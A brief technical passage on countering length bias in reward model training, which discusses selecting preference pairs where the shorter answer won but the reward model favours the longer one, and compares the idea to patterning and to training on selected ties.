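The method would make more sense for the reward model, if its training labels are sound. The useful pairs are those in which the shorter answer won but the reward model still scores the longer one higher. Patterning already works somewhat like this, since it tends to give less weight to pairs in which the winner is much longer. Training on selected ties is similar, because it uses pairs of equally good answers that the reward model scores very differently.
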